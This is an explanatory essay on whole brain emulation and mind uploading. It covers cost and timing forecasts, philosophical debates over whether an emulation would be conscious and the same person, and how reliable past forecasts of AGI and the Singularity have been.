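On current estimates, emulations would cost far more than human professionals or AI models. In the LessWrong analysis, an emulation would run at one to five times human speed, and an hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The median forecast in *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, on the prediction site Metaculus, is somewhat lower, at about $5,300 for each hour that the first emulation experiences, but only 41 people had answered. Cheaper chips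 won't close the gap with AI, because they also make AI cheaper.

The analysis leaves aside the wish to survive, which another worker can't satisfy. At $40,000 an hour, a year of life as an emulation costs about $350 million, so at first only a few billionaires could afford it. If the price halved every sixteen months, a year would cost about $340,000 around 2040 and a few hundred dollars in the early 2050s. That may be too optimistic, since most of the chips are needed for memory, which may not get cheaper as fast as processing.

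The price would deter customers, and so would having to die in the scanner or shortly before the scan. Healthy people have little reason to accept that, and governments might forbid it. The first customers would more likely be people who were dying anyway or whose brains had already been preserved. Demand also depends on what else medicine can offer them.

will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened*, put the timing question to Metaculus's forecasters. The answer was 1.5% in December 2024, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. It was 1% in November 2025 and 4.5% in 2026, by which time 85 people had forecast. In November 2025 the site's forecasters also saw a 65% chance that treatments to extend life radically would be widely available five years after AGI. They evidently expect AGI to transform biology, but not by way of uploading. If they are right about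 life extension, fewer people will want to be scanned.

When the forecast stood at 4.5%, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, so the five years it covers would end in 2035, not 2060. Those five years also start at AGI, and AI might take years more to become capable enough to do the neuroscience by itself. The figure fits the view that uploading won't follow AGI almost at once, but it doesn't cover the 25 years from 2035 to 2060.

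### If emulations came first

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson considers the reverse order, in which brain emulations ("ems") would cause a takeoff instead of resulting from one. He assumes that people learn to emulate brains cheaply before anyone builds human-level AI another way, and uses standard economics to work out what would follow.

The owner of one good em could copy it as often as there are computers to run it. The supply of workers would then depend on how fast factories make chips rather than how fast people raise and train children. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of Hanson's talk at the workshop, most ems would be copies of the most productive people. They would think much faster than humans, work long hours and earn only enough to cover their running costs, although they would live without hunger or disease. He suggested that this age could begin within the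 next century and that the transition would take less than a decade. Such an economy could also be the next growth mode he extrapolated from history.

Ems would not have to be cleverer than people for this to happen, so Chalmers's worry that a more accurate copy of a brain is not a smarter one would not apply. How suddenly it happened would depend on which prerequisite came last. In the scenarios where hardware came last, Sandberg found that $1 million would run at most one emulation at first, and society would have had years of warning from emulated animals. If neuroscience came last, the breakthrough could be abrupt. In the most extreme quarter of scenarios, $1 million would run several billion emulations from the start, though he wasn't sure how plausible those scenarios were.

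The cost of running ems would not rule out Hanson's order. If the first em cost $8,000 to $40,000 an hour and the price halved every sixteen months, ems would undercut a professional who charges $200 an hour after seven to ten years. Philosophers also took the order seriously. *Everything and More* notes that emulation had been proposed as the most promising route to human-level AI.

Few people now expect brain emulation to arrive before AGI. In October 2025, 434 forecasters put the chance at 1% in Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016). That question requires the emulated person to be lasting and sane. In 2026, the Metaculus forecast for mind uploading before AGI was 0.5%. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and made rapid progress without copying brains. AI also earns money at every stage of its development, whereas an incomplete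 emulation is of little use as a worker.

Even a determined effort to finish emulation before AGI might speed up AGI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI developers could use what neuroscientists learned long before anyone had a complete emulation. The LessWrong author thinks this effect is tiny, because recent AI draws so little on neuroscience, and estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day.

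## Would an emulated brain be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Sandberg's dates of 2059 and 2064 are for brain emulation. An emulation counts as an upload only if it is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be it, and is the same person whose brain was scanned. If either condition failed, a company could emulate a human brain on schedule without uploading anyone. A billionaire who paid $350 million for a year of life as an emulation would then have bought a replica that could describe his childhood but was not conscious, or was not him.

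Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats the two conditions separately, because an emulation could be fully conscious and still be someone new.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. The best-known argument for this comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.)

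Suppose surgeons replace a brain gradually, as in Moravec's scenario, but with chips and one neuron at a time. Each chip gives the same output as its neuron did for every input, so at every stage the patient acts and talks exactly as they would have without the surgery. Their consciousness must then do one of three things:

- **Vanish suddenly.** One replacement would have to make all the difference. Chalmers imagines redoing that replacement in ten smaller steps and asking again what happens. Either consciousness fades over the smaller steps, or it vanishes at one of them. If it never fades, the division ends with a single neuron, or a piece of one, whose replacement turns a fully conscious person into an unconscious one. He finds this extremely unlikely.
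- **Fade.** Halfway through, the patient might see only in black and white while still praising the colors of a sunset and insisting that nothing has changed. They would be conscious and thinking clearly, yet completely wrong about their own experience.
- **Persist.** The patient is right that nothing has changed.

Chalmers thinks that by far the most plausible outcome is that consciousness would persist after the whole brain had been replaced. He also argues that the new brain's experiences would be of the same kind. If instead a chip made the patient see blue where the neurons had made them see red, surgeons could install both and switch between them. The patient's experience would then flip between red and blue without the patient ever noticing.

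The argument rests on judgments about what is plausible. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind. But unlike them, Chalmers's patient has nothing wrong with how the brain works.

Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, proposes an alternative to sudden vanishing and gradual fading. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries, as a heap of sand does, and that the brain activity behind it works as a whole. Over a stretch of replacements, it could then be indeterminate whether the patient is conscious. No single neuron's replacement would end consciousness, and the patient would never have a faded experience that they mistook for a normal one. This weakens the main reason for thinking that chips can support consciousness, though it doesn't show that they can't.

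### Does consciousness need living tissue?

Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the classic argument that running a program is not enough for a mind. A man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers could fool a native speaker, but he understands none of them. Searle thought that brains produce consciousness through their biological powers, and that a simulated brain would no more be conscious than a simulated storm is wet.

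Chalmers replies that some properties carry over into a simulation. A simulated computer is still a computer, for example, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. He uses gradual replacement to argue that consciousness carries over too. He adds that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness either, so not knowing how silicon could produce it is no special reason to doubt that it can.

Searle answered the gradual replacement argument by imagining a patient who notices their sight going as chips replace their neurons, but hears their own voice say that everything is fine. But the chips send the same signals as the neurons did, so nothing in the patient's brain corresponds to the alarm they feel but can't voice, and they would need thoughts that have no effect on any neuron.

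In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) partly agree with Searle, accepting that neither a film of brain activity nor a file listing the brain's connections is conscious. They also think that a giant table storing the right response to every possible input could behave perfectly and still lack consciousness. They require that the machine's own physical states affect one another in the same pattern as the brain's, so that disturbing one of them has the same consequences as disturbing its counterpart in the brain. If consciousness depends on that pattern, any machine with the pattern is conscious. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions, and that they haven't shown that consciousness depends on the pattern.

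The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a current form of the biological view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes the view's central claim as that consciousness requires a living substrate. Kanai and Ma ask its supporters to explain what, for example, metabolism contributes. If it contributes by changing the signals between neurons, an emulation can include those changes. But if being alive is itself necessary, no emulation would be conscious. A functionalist can ask for a reason to believe that being alive is necessary, but can't rule it out.

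### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) rules out consciousness in ordinary computers for a different reason. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) start from features of experience, such as its unity, and ask what kind of physical system could have them. They answer that the system's parts must constrain one another's past and future states in a way that can't be reduced to the workings of separate pieces. Φ (phi) measures how much of this constraint would be lost by splitting the system where the split does least damage. A network whose signals flow only forward has a Φ of zero, even if it behaves just like a network with feedback loops.

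Tononi and Koch argue that a theory of consciousness must account for the cerebellum. It contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it report no loss of consciousness, so the number of neurons can't determine whether a brain is conscious.

Under IIT, Φ has to be calculated for the physical computer, not the brain it simulates. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ. They compare the emulation to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes small examples in which a simple computer simulates another system perfectly. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives the computer's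 size as 117 units. The computer and the system it simulates do the same things, but under IIT they don't have the same experience.

IIT doesn't require living tissue, though. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. So in Chalmers's thought experiment, chips inside the skull that kept the brain's wiring might preserve consciousness. But if the chips only relayed signals to a conventional computer that did the processing, consciousness could disappear without any change in what the patient said. Chalmers treats the two setups as equivalent.

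*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement to criticize this result. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that supporters of IIT accept the result because they think consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. Kanai and Ma therefore question the calculation. They see no reason why the units must be transistors, since a combination of many hardware states might better describe the machine's own organization. They also question IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale, though they don't claim to have disproved it. Without that rule, an emulation could be conscious at the scale of its simulated neurons, whatever its transistors were doing.

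### Penrose and uncomputable thought

The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thinking can't be produced by a computer program. He started from the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose claimed that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such statements are true, and he looked for the explanation in undiscovered physics inside neurons. If he is right, a digital emulation won't even behave like the person. Chalmers's argument doesn't address this objection, because it assumes that a computer can reproduce what each part of the brain does.

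The usual reply is that Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent. A program that makes mistakes, as people do, might match a mathematician's insights. Kanai and Ma add that uncomputable physics would rule out ordinary digital computers, but perhaps not a machine built to use the same physics.

### Three ways to copy Dave

Even a conscious emulation might not be the original person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of experiences. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead, so being exactly alike is not enough for being the same person. On the biological account, a person survives only as long as their brain or body does. On the psychological account, the person's memories and other mental states must continue, with earlier states causing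 later ones.

Suppose a scanner destroys Dave's brain and a computer starts running the emulation, DigiDave. Dave died in the scanner according to the biological account of identity, but the psychological account holds that he survived, as long as DigiDave is conscious and a scan is an acceptable way for one mental state to cause the next.

Now suppose the scanner is harmless, so that the original, BioDave, walks out alive. On the biological account, BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. The psychological account runs into a problem, because both have Dave's memories. If both were Dave, they would be the same person, yet BioDave can stub his toe without DigiDave feeling anything. If DigiDave is the copy, as most people would say, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. This suggests that destructive scanning kills the person scanned.

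Some philosophers reply that Dave survives as whichever candidate continues him most closely, which is BioDave if BioDave is alive and DigiDave if he isn't. The problem with this reply is that it makes whether DigiDave is Dave depend on what happened to somebody else.

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters. Suppose surgeons move the two halves of a person's brain into separate bodies, and both halves work. On a psychological theory of identity, the person would have survived if only one transplant had worked. It would be odd if the success of the second meant that the person had died, yet one person can't be identical to two. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological continuity, which one person can have with two successors at once. On this view, Dave loses little in a destructive scan, even if nobody can say that DigiDave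 *is* Dave. If the scan leaves Dave unharmed, the view doesn't settle which of the two owns his house.

Gradual replacement gives the strongest case for survival. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, he has a wholly artificial brain after 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, and if none does, he survives the whole process. A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies. Chalmers objects that the everyday replacement of matter in the brain might then be killing everyone. A supporter of the biological account can reply that a living brain renews itself with living tissue, while chips are not alive.

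Chalmers then speeds up the surgery from months to hours to seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is unclear why he should die when the replacement is instantaneous, which amounts to destructive scanning. Chalmers thinks the best response to this argument is that the intermediate stages allow a person to survive. He leans toward believing that people would survive a destructive scan, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo one. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual replacement.

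Other philosophers are more doubtful. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned toward the view that a person would survive a teletransporter, which destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, and 31% leaned toward the view that the person would die. In 2020, 35% of a broader group leaned toward survival and 40% toward death. When the question was about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 28% leaned toward survival and 54% toward death. Both procedures involve copying, so the extra pessimism presumably comes from doubts about digital minds.

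### How each view affects the date

| If this view is true | Can a computer emulate a brain? | Can anyone upload a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Thought relies on uncomputable physics | Not a digital computer | Not to a digital computer |
| Consciousness requires living tissue | Yes | Never |
| People survive only as long as their living brains or bodies | Yes | Never |
| Integrated information theory | Yes | Only to hardware with a brain-like causal structure |
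| People survive only through intermediate stages | Yes | Only by gradual replacement |
| Functionalism, with the psychological account or Parfit's view | Yes | Yes, once emulation works |

The "yes" answers in the middle column assume that the engineering succeeds. Only the view in the last row doesn't affect a forecast date near 2060. If IIT is true, Sandberg's hardware dates don't apply to uploading, because he projected the price of ordinary computing. If people can survive uploading only by going through the intermediate stages, his scanning dates don't apply either, because uploading would require devices that replace neurons in a living brain.

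Doubt about these views also lowers the odds of uploading a person. Suppose someone thinks an emulation has a 60% chance of being conscious and, if it is, a 50% chance of being the same person. The chance of both is 30%. In Sandberg's later simulation, emulation arrives by 2064 in 40% of scenarios and at some date in 80%. This person should then put the chance of uploading at 12% by 2064 and at no more than 24% by any date. Uploading has a median date only if its chance eventually reaches 50%, which would require more than 62.5% confidence that an emulation would be both conscious and the same person.

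### What nobody could learn by watching

An accurate emulation of Dave would say that it was conscious and that it was Dave, because Dave would have said so. All the views in the table except Penrose's predict this, so the statement is evidence that the emulation is accurate but not that Dave has survived. Chalmers expects that once people have friends with partly artificial brains, they will find it faintly ridiculous to doubt that those friends are conscious. He may be right about what people would believe, but they would be reacting to behavior that the surgeons had deliberately preserved.

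A failed emulation would be hard to interpret as well. If DigiDave behaved oddly, it could be because Penrose is right or because the scan missed something.

Engineers could also test an emulation's internal workings, for example by disturbing a simulated neuron and checking whether the effects match those in a brain. Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by what each theory treats as critical: behavior, computation, physical causal structure, the organization of a living body, or the body's relation to its surroundings. Tests could show which of these an emulation shares with a person, but not which ones consciousness depends on. The same disagreement already affects judgments about chatbots. In Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending as much on which theories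 the assessor favors as on how the assessor interprets the evidence.

If DigiDave were conscious, he would know it, but he could not prove it to anyone else, because an unconscious emulation would make the same claims. He also could not tell from his memories whether he was Dave or a new person who had started life with Dave's memories.

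## How do other forecasts compare, and how reliable have such forecasts been?

Published forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from about 2040 to about 2125, and Sandberg's dates of 2059 and 2064 are near the middle. Most forecasters expect AGI earlier, between 2029 and 2050.

Several of these dates come from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people forecast. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about emulation. The public can also forecast emulation on Metaculus, through the question *When will the human brain first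 be successfully emulated in full?* (2019).

| Event | Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date | Meaning or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Moravec | 1988 | About 2040 | Robots as intelligent as people |
| AGI | Kurzweil | 1999 | 2029 | Human-level AI |
| AGI | Chalmers | 2010 | Before 2100 | "More likely than not" |
| AGI | Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 | Median, if science continues without major disruption |
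| AGI | FRI's expert panel | 2026 | 2050 | Median, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AGI | Metaculus | 2026 | November 2030 | Median |
| Singularity | Good | 1966 | Before 2001 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not |
| Singularity | Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence |
| Singularity | Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | A billionfold expansion of intelligence |
| Singularity | Metaculus | 2026 | 28 months after a weak form of AGI | Median for superintelligent AI |
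| Human brain emulation | Kurzweil | 2005 | About 2040 | The technology for uploading exists |
| Human brain emulation | Sandberg | 2014 | 2059, then 2064 | Medians, if emulation ever arrives |
| Human brain emulation | Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | About 2125 | Median neuroscientist |
| Human brain emulation | Metaculus | 2025 | November 2073 | Median |
| Human brain emulation | Schons | 2026 | Late 2040s | Optimistic estimate for a generic brain, give or take 20 to 50 years |

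### Why the AGI dates differ

Part of the twenty-year gap between FRI's panel and Metaculus comes from definitions. FRI set a demanding standard by asking about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median panelist gave that an 80% chance. The panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%.

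The wording of the question can matter even more. Grace and colleagues got a median of 2047 when they asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when they asked when machines could take over every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. In a survey one year earlier, the median for tasks was about 2060.

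On Metaculus, the median forecast for a "weakly general" AI is September 2027, and the median wait from there to superintelligence is 28 months, with a range of 8 to 117. Adding the two puts superintelligence in early 2030, ten months before the site's date for the first fully general AI. The forecasts come from different groups, about 1,900 people for general AI and 357 for the wait, and medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent.

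Metaculus forecasters also gave a median estimate of 7.4% a year for world economic growth five years after AGI, though only 35 people answered. At that rate the economy would double about every ten years, compared with every few weeks or months in Hanson's next growth mode. Their median forecast therefore implies no economic Singularity five years after AGI.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran their survey between August and October 2024. They emailed 273 researchers who had published on engrams (the physical traces of memories) and 3,830 people who had presented work at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. Only 33 engram researchers and 279 COSYNE presenters responded, and about three quarters of them answered all the required questions.

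Respondents picked the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The emulation had to copy the brain's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell its behavior from the original's. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
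| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist gives human brain emulation less than a 10% chance by 2060. In Sandberg's later simulation, it arrives by 2064 in 40% of all scenarios.

The date of 2125 is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. The response rates were only 12% and 7%, so the people who answered may also differ from those who didn't, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and not emulation. Knowing how brains work also doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting when engineers will copy one.

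Survey respondents also considered whether a dead brain holds enough information for an emulation. They imagined an animal brain perfectly preserved with chemicals that fix its structure and then stored at very low temperature. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that such a brain could in theory yield an emulation with the animal's long-term memories if researchers had recorded neural activity only in other members of the species. The median rose to 62% if they had also recorded from the same animal before it died, which is no longer possible for people whose brains are already in storage.

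Respondents gave a median estimate of 41% on an easier question, whether researchers could decode at least some memories from the preserved brain. But the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median doesn't represent a typical opinion. About 70% agreed that memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but they didn't agree on how much molecular detail a scan would have to capture.

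In the preprint, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that the research organization CryoDAO funded the survey. Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death, and McKenzie works for a nonprofit that preserves brains. If these interests influenced the results, they more likely made them too optimistic.

In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast was November 2073, with a range of January 2042 to 2207 that includes Sandberg's medians and the neuroscientists'. If an emulation arrives by 2100, Metaculus forecasters expect a median of about 75,000 people to be uploaded in the busiest five years, with a range of 302 to 15.7 million.

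Researchers who work on emulation are more hopeful. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, said that human brain emulation would eventually happen and was "likely a few decades away". Allen's own article on the complexity brake was much less hopeful. The institute also reported estimates that full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly could arrive between 2029 and 2034. The surveyed neuroscientists didn't expect even a worm emulation until 2045. A convincing fruit fly emulation by 2034 would be good evidence that they were too pessimistic.

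### How the early forecasts turned out

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and none was built. Moravec did better on hardware. He expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010, and Japan's Earth Simulator passed his estimate for the brain, 10 trillion calculations per second, in 2002. Human-level AI didn't follow, but he had allowed until about 2040 for it.

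The period in which Vinge forecast the Singularity runs until 2030. He was less certain than his reputation suggests, and Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, is a whole talk on the alternative.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has made more predictions with dates than any of them, and he has graded himself generously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 that he had published in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and counted 127 (86%) as correct. Luu's *futurist predictions* quotes a breakdown from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in which 115 of the 127 were fully correct.

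Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade the same book's predictions for 2009, which he divided into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked for him directly, and others took part through a website called Youtopia. In 2020 another 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, with the results reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

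| Who graded | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | At most 14% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

These percentages don't measure skill very well, because some predictions are much easier than others. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but hardly anyone would have got the second wrong. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, since most of the predictions were specific. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* is harsher. It argues that his clearest successes often lack originality and that most of his predictions have enough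 loopholes to be nearly unfalsifiable.

Kurzweil may foresee the right developments but expect them in half the time they take. If so, his 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029 would come true in 2059, and his 2005 forecast of the Singularity in 2045 would come true in 2085. Recent progress makes doubling his timescales look excessive for AI, though it could still be right for other fields. A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil's predictions about software had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition and translation apps arrived more or less as he described, but carbon nanotube chips didn't. The five predictions for 2019 that every volunteer rated false all concerned virtual reality.

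His forecast for 2029 is therefore more plausible than his overall record suggests. It falls within Metaculus's range for general AI of March 2028 to October 2036, although it is earlier than the median and more than twenty years earlier than the FRI panel's forecast. Machines have already passed short Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. However, Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires two-hour interviews, and his broader claim, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, covers everything a human can do.

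### Do forecasters pick dates within their own lifetimes?

Kelly (2007) proposed in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that favorable predictions about future technology mostly fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. He named this the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk, Maes had compared the dates people publicly predicted for mind uploading with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every person.

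Little evidence supports the Maes-Garreau law. Maes neither published nor kept her data. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity himself and found that half of the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100.

Kurzweil, born in 1948, would turn 97 in 2045, so his forecast fits Kelly's version but not Maes's. Sandberg, born in 1972, would turn 87 in 2059. But his date came from a simulation, and it moved to 2115 when he changed the curve for computing prices, so it's hard to argue that he chose it to suit his own lifespan.

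Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the Maes-Garreau law on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these, and only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a related test on a later version of the data. If forecasters aimed for their own lifetimes, older people should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was almost zero (−0.017).

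These results count against the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They don't rule out Kelly's weaker claim that the predicted date usually falls before the forecaster's death. They also don't test Maes's claim about uploading. AI Impacts points out that wishful thinking should be stronger in predictions about uploading, because uploading might save the forecaster's life and human-level AI by itself would not.

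The neuroscientists' survey provides some evidence on uploading, since its median date of 2125 is too late for nearly everyone who answered to live to see it. Enthusiasts may still be prone to wishful thinking, but their predictions could fit Maes's pattern without it. People who expect uploading within their lifetimes have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 2125, so public predictions would cluster early even if every forecaster were honest and careful.

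### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala did find support for a different suspicion, that forecasters always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away. A date that close makes the forecaster's work seem important, but it is far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong for most of the forecaster's career. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the 1980s, showed a similar pattern.

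Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, a finding that people still repeat. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it came from a spreadsheet mistake, and both authors agreed. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they had read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

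Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who made them, and the results appear in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The samples are small, but they suggest that forecasts depend on who is asked. People who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

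### When experts expected too little

Skeptics have made the opposite mistake. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia". His main reason was that researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so his guess could still be right, but few forecasters would now defend it.

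Yudkowsky replied in the comments that not knowing how to build something is different from knowing that it is far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. If he is right, a forecaster who finds a problem baffling should widen the range of dates instead of moving all of them later.

Forecasters have also been too cautious about particular tests:

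- **Competition mathematics.** In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best AI to score about 13% by June 2022, and it scored 50%.
- **The International Mathematical Olympiad.** In a 2022 tournament run by FRI, AI experts gave a median chance of 8.6% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.
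- **FRI's current panel.** In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), FRI said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These errors are a reason to think that AGI could come before the expert panel's date of 2050. By themselves they don't show how much earlier, because an AI can do very well on a mathematics test and still be unable to do many other kinds of work.

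### Why success with AI benchmarks says little about brains

Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on when experts judge well. Experts do best on repeated tasks with quick, clear feedback, and worst on unique events where nobody finds out for decades who was right. Forecasting benchmark scores is now close to the first kind of task, because new models come out every few weeks and anyone can compare their scores with the forecast. The first emulation of a human brain would be a unique event, and forecasters have no earlier success to learn from because nobody has yet emulated even the worm's nervous system.

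An AI company can often raise a model's test score by buying more chips or training the model for longer, but mapping a brain also requires microscopes and prepared tissue. Schons describes a Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons. Correctly predicting a model's mathematics score doesn't show that a forecaster knows how fast people can build microscopes or prepare tissue.

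Armstrong and Sotala nevertheless thought emulation might be easier to forecast than AI in one respect. They distinguished "grind", which enough money and labor will complete, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind, and Armstrong and Sotala considered emulation one of the few routes to AI for which anyone had convincingly argued that grind would be enough.

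That argument is stronger for scanning than for the neuroscience. Engineers can estimate how many microscopes a brain would need once they know what detail the scans must capture. The surveyed neuroscientists couldn't agree on that, and forecasters have no prices or production schedules from which to predict the discovery that would settle it.
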